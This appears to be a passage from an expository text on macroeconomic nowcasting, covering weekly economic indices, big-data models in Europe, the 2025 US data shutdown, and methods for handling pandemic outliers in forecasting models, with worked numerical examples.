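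Weekly seasonal adjustment is difficult even with a long history, because holidays move between weeks, months do not contain a whole number of weeks, and a year is slightly longer than 52 weeks. In 2020 the usual method of dividing unemployment claims by a seasonal factor also failed, because seasonal effects did not grow in proportion to claims. Suppose claims are normally 200,000 a week but 20% higher, or 240,000, in a certain week of the year. If claims in that week jump to 6 million, dividing by 1.2 removes 1 million as seasonal, although the usual seasonal excess is only 40,000. In September 2020 the Labor Department switched to subtracting seasonal effects.

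Adjusting weekly data for seasons, calendar effects and excess volatility can considerably improve an index built from them. Wegmüller, Glocker and Guggia (2021), in *Weekly economic activity*, built an adjusted index for Switzerland and tested it on the data available at the time. It nowcast GDP growth more accurately than established monthly indicators, and significantly more accurately than a similar index built from unadjusted series. Wegmüller and Glocker (2023), in *US weekly economic index*, applied the same adjustments to the American index and significantly improved its nowcasts. Some of the original American index's errors therefore came from how the data were processed rather than from the data themselves.

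The selection of indicators is a more serious problem in a crisis. In 2020 many people followed restaurant bookings, flights and cinema tickets because those industries had collapsed. An index that gives too much weight to the worst-hit industries exaggerates both the fall in output and the damage that remains during the recovery. If industries making up 10% of the economy shrink by 80% and the rest shrinks by 2%, total output falls by 9.8%, but an index that gives the worst-hit industries half its weight falls by 41%. If those industries then recover only to 60% below normal while everything else returns to normal, output is 6% below normal and the index is 30% below.

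A forecaster can correct the scale of a series with a long history by comparing it with past GDP. But most of these series had little history, and no earlier recession had hit the same industries so hard. Lewis and colleagues left them out because they expected that adding them would make the index too pessimistic. They also rejected card data because the suppliers' coverage had changed over time, though they thought an adjusted version might be useful.

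Electricity output has the opposite bias. In the US, it had returned to its pre-pandemic level by early August 2020, when many services were still far from normal. The data were available quickly and covered almost everyone, but on their own they would have made the recovery look nearly complete. Electricity's low weight of 0.12 limited its effect on the index.

### Europe's thousand series

Barbaglia, Frattarolo and colleagues (2023), economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested these sources on a much larger scale in *Testing big data in a big crisis*. They collected 1,134 series for the euro area and its four largest economies, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. They call conventional statistics, surveys and financial prices "fat data". Their "big data" include electricity use, internet searches, air quality, flights, Airbnb reviews, phone-based mobility and the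 tone of news reports. They updated the data set every Friday but averaged everything by month, so their models benefited from early data but not from week-to-week changes.

They used many kinds of model, including bridge-type regressions on one indicator at a time, a dynamic factor model, MIDAS regressions, a mixed-frequency vector autoregression and several machine-learning methods. They then averaged the nowcasts, giving more weight to models that had forecast well:

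weight of a model ∝ prior weight × past forecasting performance

Before 2020 all the models had the same prior weight. Keeping equal weights in the second quarter of 2020 would have favoured models that had worked in normal times but barely reacted to the lockdowns. So in April the economists asked 40 colleagues how much the lockdown had reduced activity in each industry, and used the answers to calculate a plausible fall in GDP. Models with nowcasts near that figure got a higher prior weight. If the survey implied a fall of 12%, for instance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a nowcast of −8% would get 61% of the maximum prior weight and a nowcast of zero about 1%.

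The table shows the average absolute error of the combined nowcast divided by that of a random walk, a form of no-change forecast. Values below one mean that the combined nowcast was more accurate.

| Period and timing of nowcast | France | Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, first month of quarter | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| Before the pandemic, third month | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
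| Including the pandemic, first month | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Including the pandemic, third month | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

*Average absolute error relative to a random walk. The samples start in late 2011.*

Adding six pandemic quarters to the previous 33 changes Spain's first-month nowcast from 67% worse than the benchmark to 64% better. Much of this change comes from the benchmark's very large errors in 2020. Even with the pandemic included, the third-month gains in France, Italy and Spain were significant only at the 10% level. The test used GDP data as revised to July 2022.

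A better way to measure the new data's contribution is to compare the results with those of the same method using only conventional series. Adding the new data reduced errors in all four countries over the period as a whole, and the gain jumped in early 2020. In France and Spain, it kept growing throughout that year. In Germany, and to a lesser extent in Italy, the new data improved the nowcasts in the first two quarters, then made them worse until the end of the year.

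Barbaglia and colleagues rank series by the total weight of the models that include them, and the top series varied by country. In the second quarter of 2020, big data made up about 80% of the top series in Germany and Italy and 60% in France and Spain. Electricity accounted for about a quarter of the top series in Germany, where air quality and Airbnb data also ranked highly. In Italy, about three-quarters of the top series were measures of news coverage. In the third quarter, the share of big data dropped to 10–15% in every country. It stayed low partly because the team added about 60 conventional series at the end of the year. These shares show which series the method relied on, but not how much each improved accuracy.

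The list included several monthly series because they came out without delay, but it excluded all mobility series and counts of COVID cases or deaths because their histories were too short. Speed of publication thus seems to have mattered more than frequency.

The choice of data also affected nowcasts for the third quarter. Models with flights and tourism predicted a further decline, because travel was still restricted, while models with industrial data predicted a quick recovery. The economists again adjusted the prior weights, this time to favour models in which activity returned to its earlier level. The combined nowcast was significantly more accurate with these weights than with equal ones, so some of its success came from judgment about lockdowns rather than from the thousand series. The working-paper version, *Testing Big Data in a Big Crisis* (Barbaglia, Frattarolo and colleagues,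 2022), describes the lockdown information as crucial for separating the signal in the big data from the noise.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used only search data for its Weekly Tracker. As Barbaglia and colleagues describe it, a neural network learns how Google searches relate to GDP growth from quarterly data, and the OECD then applies that relation to weekly searches. The method covers dozens of countries, including those with slow official statistics. In tests on data not used to fit it, the model was more accurate than an autoregression on past growth. But the weekly estimates depend on the assumption that searches relate to GDP in the same way within a quarter as between quarters, which can't be checked because there are no official weekly GDP figures.

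### When the weekly index did not help

O’Trakoun added the monthly average of the Weekly Economic Index to ordinary forecasting models and found no consistent improvement. He forecast US car sales and the production of information-technology equipment up to twelve months ahead. For car sales during the pandemic, a model based on past sales had an average error of 14.8% one month ahead and 23.3% three months ahead. Adding the index raised these errors to 15.2% and 26.7%. Adding it to a model that used both past sales and common movements in 181 monthly series raised the three-month error from 22.1% to 27.6%.

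The results for technology equipment were mixed at short horizons. The index reduced the average error from 2.2% to 1.9% one month ahead but raised it from 4.4% to 8.9% twelve months ahead.

This result is weaker evidence against weekly data than it first appears, because the experiment removed their main advantage, timeliness. O'Trakoun gave every model complete and fully revised data for the current month, which a real forecaster would not have had until weeks or months later. In April 2020 the weekly index was useful mainly because the monthly figures were not yet available. The index also starts in 2008, so the models that included it had less data to learn from, which may explain some of their extra error. There is also no particular reason to expect a measure of this week's activity to predict car sales a year from now.

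His result does count against the common practice in 2020 of adding a popular new series to an existing model and expecting better forecasts. Car sales recovered differently from the rest of the economy, first because people bought more goods and later because computer chips were scarce. An accurate measure of overall activity could not have captured either effect.

### Combining weekly data with slower statistics

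More recent research mostly combines weekly series with monthly and quarterly ones instead of building an index from weekly data alone. Chan and co-authors (2023) explain that weekly indicators may mainly reflect activity in particular industries, while GDP covers all industries. Their model produces weekly estimates of US GDP that are tied to the official figures. Baumeister and co-authors (2024) built a similar mixed-frequency model for each of the 50 states.

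*Tracking the economy at high frequency* (Bajaña-Villagómez, García-Albán and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and extends it to Ecuador, where GDP figures appear about 105 days after the quarter ends. Its factor model uses eight weekly, five monthly and four quarterly series. It divides each month into four "pseudo-weeks", starting on the 1st, 8th, 15th and 22nd, so that every quarter has exactly twelve and yearly changes always compare the same dates.

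Ecuador also shows that weekly data are not always published quickly. Its weekly import and export figures come out only once a month, with a delay of about 45 days. They show how sharply trade fell within a month, but forecasters get them no sooner than monthly totals. Other series no longer tracked economic activity in 2020 as they had before. Bank lending kept growing while monthly sales fell by nearly 40%, partly because banks let customers postpone repayments. Lending and sales had fallen together in the 2015–16 recession, so the growth in lending would have raised the forecasts of a model based on that experience.

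*Nowcasting tail risk to economic activity at a weekly frequency (replication data)* reports that estimates of the risk of very low growth usually become more accurate as data arrive during the quarter, and that here too monthly series contribute more than weekly ones. Bańbura and colleagues had found much the same for ordinary nowcasts before the pandemic. Weekly data help most in the few weeks between a sudden change and the first monthly figures that cover it.

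### The shutdown of autumn 2025

In October 2025, a US government shutdown interrupted the official statistics. By its fifteenth day, BLS and BEA had suspended data collection and processing, according to the Private Enterprise Research Center's *Data Shutdown* (2025). The GDP release and unemployment claims due on 30 October did not appear, though private groups and regional Federal Reserve banks continued to publish their surveys (ARY News, *U.S. government shutdown*). The Private Enterprise Research Center's *Shutdown Stall* (2025) reports that BLS cancelled the October unemployment rate and moved November's from 5 to 16 December.

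Models built on official data lost inputs immediately. The independent forecaster 4lights normally used about 240 data points per quarter and was missing roughly 27% of them, according to its *When the Government Shuts Down, the Data Goes Dark*. The publishers of another set of indicators could not calculate them at all, according to The Daily Economy's *Business Conditions Monthly September 2025* (2025).

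Some weekly data remained available during the shutdown because they did not depend entirely on federal agencies. People file unemployment claims with their state, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Amid the shutdown data blackout, state unemployment insurance claims* notes that the state records were still available. Goldman Sachs used data from most states to estimate national claims at 224,000, up from 218,000 the week before (PBS News' *Without a new jobs report, U.S. flying blind on hiring*). The Weekly Economic Index also continued to appear, at least at first, with a reading of 2.40% for the week ending 27 September (The Capital Spectator's *GDP Stays Strong, But Job Cuts and Shutdown Cloud Q4 Outlook*). But the index also relies heavily on government records, since its two series on unemployment claims make up about a quarter of its total absolute weight.

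The Richmond Fed's *Phantom Figures* used the Chicago Fed's weekly measure of retail prices to judge what had happened to prices in October. That measure had been a reasonable guide to the official index of goods prices. The simple alternative, drawing a straight line between the September and November figures, needs no weekly data but has to wait for the November figure.

The episode was a good test of whether substitutes would be available, but it revealed little about their accuracy because conditions were so steady. Claims barely moved, and GDP was 2.0% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so a forecast of ordinary growth would also have done well. Nobody can check the October unemployment estimates, because no official rate exists for that month. The Economic Policy Institute noted that no private data could replace the official figures on labour supply, which mattered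 more than usual because immigration had slowed sharply.

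## Why good data still gave wrong magnitudes

The April figures available by mid-May 2020 described that month reasonably well, yet models that used them produced estimates of second-quarter growth ranging from about −31% to below −100%. One reason is that a linear model applies a relationship estimated from small movements to a movement many times larger. The extreme figures cause a separate problem later, when they enter the sample and distort the coefficients the model uses for other quarters.

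### A slope from ordinary months

Suppose a forecaster predicts annualised GDP growth, y, from the percentage change in payroll employment in the first month of the quarter, m. The coefficients are invented:

y = 1 + 10m

In ordinary months payrolls grow by 0.05% to 0.25%, which gives nowcasts between 1.5% and 3.5%. In April 2020 they fell by about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous record fall, according to Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*. The equation then gives

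1 + 10 × (−15) = −149

The advance estimate was −32.9%. The same equation gives a believable −8% for the previous record fall, which was a little under 1%. The slope would have to be about 2.3 instead of 10 to match the second quarter of 2020.

The slope is too steep for April because it reflects the tendency of weak months to occur together. By the 1–2–3–2–1 formula, a 1% fall in output in the first month of a quarter lowers quarterly growth by 1 point, or about 4 points at an annual rate. If output moves one for one with jobs, that accounts for 4 of the 10 points in the slope. The other 6 arise because a poor April usually follows a poor March and precedes a poor May.

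In 2020, payrolls fell far less in March than in April, and they rose in May. A forecaster who counted only April's fall would have predicted a quarterly decline of 15%, which compounds to an annual rate of −48%. The rest of the gap to −32.9% would come from the partial recovery in May and June and from output falling less than employment.

### What one extreme month does to a regression

Now suppose the forecaster had estimated the line from five ordinary quarters. Payroll growth was 0.05%, 0.10%, 0.15%, 0.20% and 0.25%, and GDP growth was 1.7%, 1.7%, 2.6%, 2.9% and 3.6%. Least squares gives exactly the equation above. Adding the second quarter of 2020, with payrolls at −15% and GDP at −32.9%, changes it to

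y = 2.2 + 2.3m

The new line fits the collapse almost perfectly but is nearly useless for other quarters. If payrolls fell by 0.3% at the start of an ordinary recession, the old line would give growth of −2.0% and the new one +1.5%. Least squares weights each observation by its squared distance from the average, so the pandemic quarter supplies more than 99.9% of the information about the slope.

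Larger models with decades of data had the same problem. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimated a vector autoregression (VAR) for US unemployment, employment, consumption and prices on monthly data from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated March, April and May 2020 as ordinary months, the estimated effects of an unemployment shock grew without limit. When they dropped those three months from the 378 in the sample, the estimates were sensible.

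Jung (2025), in *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP*, gives a general argument that linear estimates are biased in crises. Suppose growth responds to an indicator x with slope β₁ in normal quarters and β₂ in crises, and that a fraction π of quarters are crises. The fitted slope is then

β̄ = (1 − π)β₁ + πβ₂

and the average error in a crisis, outcome minus forecast, is

(1 − π)(β₂ − β₁)x̄

where x̄ is the average of the indicator in crises. The rarer crises are, the closer the fitted slope is to the normal one and the larger the error when a crisis comes. With slopes of 10 and 2.3, crises in 2% of quarters and x̄ at −15, growth would turn out 113 points higher than forecast.

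Jung expects the opposite error, with linear models understating how far GDP falls. That happens if the slope is steeper in crises than in normal quarters, but the formula also allows the reverse. The formula weights the two slopes only by how often each applies, which seems to require that the indicator vary about as much in normal quarters as in crises. It varied far more in 2020, so adding the pandemic to the sample moves the fitted slope almost to the crisis value and shifts the bias to normal quarters.

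### Protecting the coefficients

The simplest protection is to leave the extreme months out of estimation. A more gradual one gives them less weight. Both fit into a VAR with a scale factor s on its shocks:

zₜ = c + A₁zₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚzₜ₋ₚ + sₜeₜ

Here z contains the variables and e contains the shocks, which have the same typical size throughout. Setting s to one for a month treats it like any other, and setting s to infinity is equivalent to dropping it. For values in between, dividing each month's data by s gives an ordinary regression that weights the month by 1/s².

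Lenza and Primiceri use the fact that everyone knew when the turmoil began. They set s to one until February 2020, estimate it freely for March, April and May, and let it fade afterwards:

s = 1 + (s_May − 1)ρʲ

where j is the number of months since May. Their estimates centre on about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April gets 1/4,900 of an ordinary month's weight. They could not estimate ρ, because their data stopped in May, so they assumed it was most likely about 0.8. At that value, shocks would still be about 9 times their normal size in September 2020 and 4 times in January 2021.

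The table applies April's weight to the jobs regression. For the last column, the five ordinary observations appear 60 times each.

| Treatment of the pandemic quarter | Slope, 5 ordinary observations | Slope, 300 ordinary observations |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Weight of 1/4,900 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Full weight | 2.3 | 2.4 |

*Invented example. The true slope in ordinary quarters is 10.*

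One extreme point at full weight distorts the slope even when the sample has 300 ordinary observations. With the reduced weight, the point barely changes the slope in a long sample but still halves it in a short one.

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, left out the pandemic months when estimating their model. They took a model they had published in 2015, with eight monthly and three quarterly US series, estimated it on data from 1964 to January 2020 and changed nothing else. They published its forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so hindsight could not improve them.

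At the end of April, the model predicted a quarterly fall in GDP of 2.8%, while the actual fall was 9.4% in the data the paper used. Much of that error arose because the figures for output, jobs and spending ended in March. A month later the model had the April figures and overestimated the downturn, predicting that GDP would stay 15–20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021. Including the pandemic months in estimation made the error larger, lowering the median forecast for the end of 2020 to more than 40% below the December 2019 level.

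From July 2020, Schorfheide and Song's forecasts were about as good as those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their July forecast showed GDP returning to its pre-pandemic level in the second half of 2021, and was closer to the outcome than the survey's median, which was 3–5% lower. They judged accuracy from graphs because they had only seventeen forecast dates. They recommend leaving out the data from March to June 2020 and using all the data after that.

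Lenza and Primiceri accept this for estimating coefficients but object to it for forecasting. Without the pandemic data, a model's error bands are too narrow because they are based on the size of pre-pandemic shocks. In their 2020 paper, they wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the 2022 version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, they softened this to "may underestimate". Neither version supports the objection with a record of forecast accuracy. The 2020 forecasts are illustrations that take a path for unemployment as given.

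Schorfheide and Song tried the fading scale factor in their own model in 2021. It gave similar central forecasts, slightly more accurate for GDP in January, but its bands were far too wide because the estimated volatility faded too slowly. This does not refute the objection, because wide bands were appropriate in the summer of 2020, before the third-quarter rebound, and much less so a year later. The right width depended on how quickly the turmoil would end, which forecasters could not tell from data up to May 2020.

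### Reading the current quarter

Good coefficients do not guarantee a good nowcast, because the model still has to interpret the extreme figure itself. Carriero and colleagues illustrate this with a simple autoregression without a constant, whose forecast h periods ahead is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ρʰyₜ

A forecaster can estimate ρ entirely on data from before 2020, but yₜ is still the pandemic figure. This is why the illustrative AR(2), with its coefficients held fixed, forecast −8.5% for the third quarter. Schorfheide and Song's May 2020 forecasts were wrong for the same reason. The pandemic had not affected their coefficients, but shocks in their data had always had lasting effects, so their model forecast lasting effects from the pandemic too.

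Carriero and colleagues therefore also test a model that treats extreme figures as missing, both in estimation and as the starting point of the forecast. This removes the exaggerated response but also discards any information in the size of the figures. GDPNow's old outlier rule lost information in the same way when it rejected the March 2020 jump in unemployment claims.

A surprising figure moves the nowcast less when the model attributes more of the surprise to noise. In the earlier example of news and weights, a figure's weight in the nowcast was P/(P + σ²), where P is the remaining variance of the common factor behind all the series and σ² is the variance of the noise in that figure's series. Suppose P is 4, σ² is 1, and a figure comes in 30 points below the model's prediction.

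| What the model assumes | P | σ² | Weight | Change in nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | −24.0 |
| Noise in this series is 10 times larger | 4 | 100 | 0.04 | −1.2 |
| Common movement is 10 times larger | 400 | 1 | 1.00 | −29.9 |
| Both are 10 times larger | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | −24.0 |

*Invented example, change in percentage points. "Times larger" refers to standard deviations.*

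A model gives the figure almost no weight if it attributes it to noise in one series, and nearly full weight if it attributes it to the whole economy. Lenza and Primiceri's factor scales all shocks equally, as in the last row, so it protects the coefficients without changing the weight of the newest data. For the same reason, it does not correct a slope that is too steep for a movement of this size.

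### Outliers, fat tails and a COVID factor

Many forecasting models already let the size of shocks change over time, a feature called stochastic volatility. The usual version assumes that changes in volatility last, so after April 2020 it predicts years of enormous shocks. Carriero and colleagues add a multiplier, o, for brief bursts. For a single series, the forecast error is

vₜ = √λₜ · oₜ · εₜ

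log λₜ = log λₜ₋₁ + hₜ

where ε is an ordinary shock with a variance of one, λ is the lasting part of the variance and h is its change. The multiplier o equals 1 in most months. With a small probability, which the model estimates for each series, it takes a value between 2 and 20 for that month only. Their preferred version has a second multiplier for smaller and more frequent outliers. Unlike Lenza and Primiceri's method, the model has to detect the outliers itself, so it can also be used for earlier or future crises.

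They tested these models on 16 monthly US series. With constant volatility, the pandemic data pushed some forecasts to historically extreme paths. The versions that allowed for outliers gave wide error bands that they found plausible, though they call this judgment subjective. The version that allowed only for large outliers fitted the pandemic data best. In forecasts for 1975 to 2017, the preferred version was modestly more accurate than ordinary stochastic volatility, but the ordinary version fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007.

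Another approach replaces the normal distribution with one that has fatter tails, in which extreme values are less surprising. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2023), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, do this in a dynamic factor model. Hong (2026), in *How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?*, writes their equation as

Δ(yₜ − oₜ) = cₜ + Λ(L)fₜ + uₜ

where Δ is the change from one period to the next, c is a slowly changing average and u is the movement peculiar to each series. Λ(L) lets each series respond to the common factor f with its own delays. The outlier o follows a Student-t distribution, a standard fat-tailed alternative to the normal. It affects the level of a series, so a one-month outlier appears in growth rates as a fall followed by an equal rise. This suits a V-shaped disturbance in a single series.

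The discount that fat tails imply is easy to calculate. When errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom (fewer means fatter tails), an observation e standard units from the model's prediction has a weight of

(ν + 1) / (ν + e²)

With ν at 4, a surprise of one unit gets a weight of 1, a surprise of five gets 0.17 and a surprise of fifty gets 0.002. The pull on the estimate is the weight times the surprise, or 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Beyond a certain size, a larger surprise therefore moves the estimate less. This is sensible when the surprise is a clerical error, but it is a serious drawback in April 2020 unless other series lead the model to attribute the fall to the common factor.

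*Advances in nowcasting economic activity* (2024), the journal version of the paper by Antolin-Diaz and his co-authors, reports that their model beat both benchmark models and professional forecasters at predicting US GDP growth in real time. The model also allows different series to respond to the same shock at different speeds, so its success cannot be credited to fat tails alone.

The New York Fed's 2023 model combines several of these remedies. Almuzara and colleagues let volatility change and allow occasional outliers, between 2 and 5 times the normal size, in both the common factors and the individual series. If several related series surprise the model at once, it raises the volatility of their common factor. If only one does, it raises the volatility of that series. In simplified form, with the COVID factor written as q, a series follows

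xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + κᵢqₜ + eᵢₜ

where q is zero except from March to September 2020. The ordinary coefficients λ no longer have to explain why restaurants closed while other businesses kept going, because κ can do that.

The weakness is that the model has to estimate κ from seven unusual months. The reconstruction re-estimated its coefficients on 1 April 2020, when it had almost no data on the new factor, and not again until July. In between, its nowcast fell to −143.1%. The limit of 5 on outliers may have contributed, since April's job losses were far more than five times an ordinary surprise. A temporary factor is thus most useful after the crisis, when it keeps the crisis months from distorting the other coefficients.

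From 2006 to 2019, the new model's final nowcasts had an MSFE of 1.3 against the advance estimates, compared with 1.5 for the original model. The COVID factor was inactive in those years, so it did not contribute to the improvement. From the fourth quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023, the new model's MSFE was 7.7. Almuzara and colleagues do not report results for a version without the factor, so its contribution to accuracy is unknown.

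### A test on French GDP

Hong, an economist at the Bank of England, compared these treatments of outliers within a single dynamic factor model. The data are 27 French series, and the nowcasts start in 2005 and take account of publication delays but not of data revisions. One version has Student-t outliers, another has rare large outliers, and a hybrid has both:

shock = σₜ · o_medium · o_large · ηₜ

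where σ is stochastic volatility and η an ordinary shock. Before the pandemic, the average monthly series had about 14 moderate outliers and fewer than one very large one. The Student-t version found about 10 moderate outliers and almost no large ones. The version with rare outliers found one moderate and nearly three large. The hybrid found about 9 moderate outliers and 0.4 large ones. It was the closest to the data on large outliers, while the Student-t version was closer on moderate ones.

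| Model | Point error: before COVID | Point error: COVID | Point error: after | Density score: before COVID | Density score: COVID | Density score: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| Student-t outliers | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| Rare large outliers | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Stochastic volatility only | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.20 |

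*Results relative to a basic factor model with constant volatility; below one is better. Point error is the RMSFE. The density score measures the whole predicted range of outcomes.*

During the pandemic, the hybrid cut the point error by 34% and the density score by 54%. Before the pandemic it was no better than stochastic volatility alone, and afterwards it was slightly worse than the basic model. This pattern fits Hong's description of outlier models as "crisis insurance".

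The hybrid's estimates of pre-pandemic GDP volatility were also more stable. Adding the first wave of COVID data changed them by 9%, compared with 47% for stochastic volatility alone and 75% for the version with rare outliers.

The gain in accuracy was less steady. Over the whole period to 2022, the hybrid's point error was 58% below the basic model's in the first month of the quarter, 3% below in the second and 57% below in the third. If the hybrid simply handled extreme data better, its advantage should not have almost disappeared in the second month. Allowing for only one kind of outlier also made the pandemic point errors larger than the basic model's, so the combination's success may depend on details of this data set.

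### Models without a fixed slope

Non-linear methods tackle the slope directly, by letting the relation between indicators and GDP change with the size of the movement. Regression trees do this by sorting past observations into groups. A tree might first ask whether industrial production fell by more than a certain amount, then whether a business survey was weak, and so on. Each final group has its own predicted growth rate. Huber and colleagues add up 250 small trees:

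f(x) = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g₂₅₀(x)

In a simplified example with a single tree for Germany, adding the pandemic data put one new question at the top of the tree, which was whether production fell by more than 17% in the previous month. All six pandemic months went into the new branch, and the rest of the tree stayed the same. The extreme data therefore don't affect the tree's other predictions, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide which months to drop.

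Until the sample includes a crisis, a tree has the opposite weakness to a straight line, because its prediction stays flat beyond the most extreme value in the sample. If the worst group in the jobs example had averaged growth of −6%, a single tree would have predicted −6% for a 15% fall in payrolls, whereas the line predicted −149%.

Huber and colleagues compared their model with a linear VAR in the four largest euro-area economies, using six series and the data releases available at the time. The table shows errors for nowcasts made in the third month of each quarter, starting in 2011.

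| Country | Trees, to end of 2019 | Linear, to end of 2019 | Trees, to mid-2020 | Linear, to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| France | 0.31 | 0.30 | 2.06 | 1.50 |
| Italy | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| Spain | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

*RMSFE for quarterly GDP growth, not annualised, in percentage points.*

With the first half of 2020 included, the linear model had smaller errors than the trees in every country except Spain. But the trees gave the actual outcomes a higher probability in all four countries and all three months of the quarter, because their error bands were wider. The bands widened because few past observations resembled the pandemic. They were still too narrow, but by less than the linear model's. Adding COVID cases and mobility data raised these probabilities further in March, April and May 2020.

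A Gaussian process makes the problem of unfamiliar data explicit. Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024), in *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, use one to nowcast US GDP growth and inflation from up to about 120 monthly series. The method predicts from past quarters in which the indicators looked similar. With a single indicator, the similarity between two quarters is

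k(x, x′) = ξ exp(−½λ(x − x′)²)

where ξ sets the overall scale and λ how quickly similarity fades with distance. If λ is 1 and the indicator is in standard deviations, similarity falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of one, 1% at three and practically nothing at ten. When a quarter resembles no earlier one, the predicted effect of the indicators returns to the starting assumption of zero. The model's uncertainty rises to its maximum, but its central forecast barely responds to the data. A method like this will tend to underreact to a month like April 2020, whereas a linear model overreacts.

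Over a test period starting in the early 1990s, Hauzenberger and colleagues found that non-linear relations helped more with forecasts of later quarters than with nowcasts. The Gaussian process was more accurate than regression trees, and letting volatility change over time improved the results of whichever method they used. The flexible models had their greatest advantage when the least data on the target quarter was available.

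Jung tested non-linear methods, which some argue are needed because linear estimates are biased in crises, on a related task: estimating monthly GDP from quarterly figures and monthly indicators for the US, Britain, Germany and China. Neither a neural network nor a tree-based method systematically beat the linear methods in any country. The best US result came from a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. With one lag of the indicators, it explained 87% of the variation in the comparison series. The standard linear method explained 72% without lags, and with two lags it did worse than a simple average. Jung attributes the weak results of the flexible methods to short samples, typically 60 to 130 quarters, with very few crises from which a model could learn a different slope.

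## How a few quarters decide which method looks best

Nowcasting methods are hard to estimate and to judge when the sample contains very few crises. A single quarter like the second quarter of 2020 can determine which method has the lowest average squared error, almost regardless of the other quarters.

Economists had noticed a milder form of this problem before the pandemic. In *Forecasting Output*, Chauvet and Potter (2013) tested several widely used models of US GDP growth on the data available at the time. The models included vector autoregressions, a structural model of the whole economy and a factor model that switches between expansion and recession. All of them made larger errors in recessions. In expansions, a simple autoregression on past GDP was about as accurate as any of them, so any advantage the elaborate models had came from recessions.

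A model's average accuracy over expansions and recessions can be a poor guide to its accuracy in either. Siliverstovs gives the example of a regression with several monthly indicators. Its RMSFE for 1985 to 2011 was up to 22% lower than that of an AR(2), but his earlier study of the model found the two about equally accurate in expansions, with a gap of almost 60% in recessions. Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, also found the largest gains in recessions, but they found modest gains in expansions too.

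### The New York Fed nowcast from 2002 to 2020

In his main comparison, Siliverstovs compared the original New York Fed Staff Nowcast with the historical mean, his version of the constant-growth forecast, over the 74 quarters from 2002 Q1 to 2020 Q2. He used 21 weekly nowcasts for each quarter, from 20 weeks before the advance estimate to the week of its release. He measured the errors against BEA's second estimates.

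| Weeks before the advance estimate | Expansions (65 quarters) | 2007–09 recession (7 quarters) | All quarters to 2019 | All quarters to 2020 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +71.8 | −22.7 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
| 10 | +28.0 | −72.9 | −30.8 | −81.8 |
| 0 | −2.2 | −92.2 | −54.6 | −68.6 |

*MSFE of the New York Fed nowcast compared with that of the historical mean, % difference. A negative number means that the nowcast was more accurate.*

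In expansions, the nowcast was less accurate than a constant forecast until about four weeks before the release, when the two became roughly equal. Its final lead of 2.2% depends on which official GDP figures it is measured against. The nowcast's MSFE was 9% lower than the historical mean's when measured against the advance estimates, but 7% higher when measured against the data of September 2020.

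The final nowcasts had a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 2.2 in both expansions and the 2007–09 recession. The benchmark, the historical mean, also had an MSFE of 2.2 in expansions, but 28.7 in the recession. The seven recession quarters account for about 98% of the model's total reduction in squared errors relative to the benchmark between 2002 and 2019. The nowcasts for those quarters come from a reconstruction for 2002–15, whose designers already knew about the financial crisis.

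The overall ranking depends on how many recession quarters the sample happens to contain. Let C be the model's extra MSFE in expansions, G its gain in recessions and p the share of recession quarters. The model has the lower overall MSFE if

p > C / (C + G)

Ten weeks before the release, C was 0.62 and G was 20.9, so the model would beat the other method overall if recessions made up more than 3% of quarters. Twenty weeks before, C was 1.58 and G was 6.6, and the threshold was 19%. Recessions made up 10% of quarters up to 2019, so the model beat the other method at ten weeks but not at twenty.

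A few quarters can also decide which benchmark economists choose. Over 2002–19, the AR(2) had a 9% lower MSFE than the historical mean for forecasts one quarter ahead, which makes it look harder to beat. But it was less accurate than the mean in expansions, so a researcher who chose it for its lower average error would have had the easier benchmark in nine out of ten quarters.

### How one quarter overturns an average

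A running total makes the influence of individual quarters visible. For each quarter, the researcher subtracts the benchmark's squared error from the model's, then adds up the differences:

Dₜ = (e²₁,model − e²₁,benchmark) + … + (e²ₜ,model − e²ₜ,benchmark)

The running total of differences in squared forecast errors rises in quarters when the benchmark is more accurate and falls when the model is more accurate. A steady slope suggests a consistent difference in accuracy, while a sudden jump suggests a single unusual quarter. Dividing the final total by the number of quarters gives the difference in MSFE.

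Suppose a model misses by 2 points in each of nine ordinary quarters and a benchmark misses by 1. In the tenth quarter, output collapses, and the model misses by 30 points and the benchmark by 31.

| Quarter | Model's error | Benchmark's error | Difference in squares | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| Ninth | 2 | 1 | +3 | +27 |
| Tenth | 30 | 31 | −61 | −34 |

*Invented example.*

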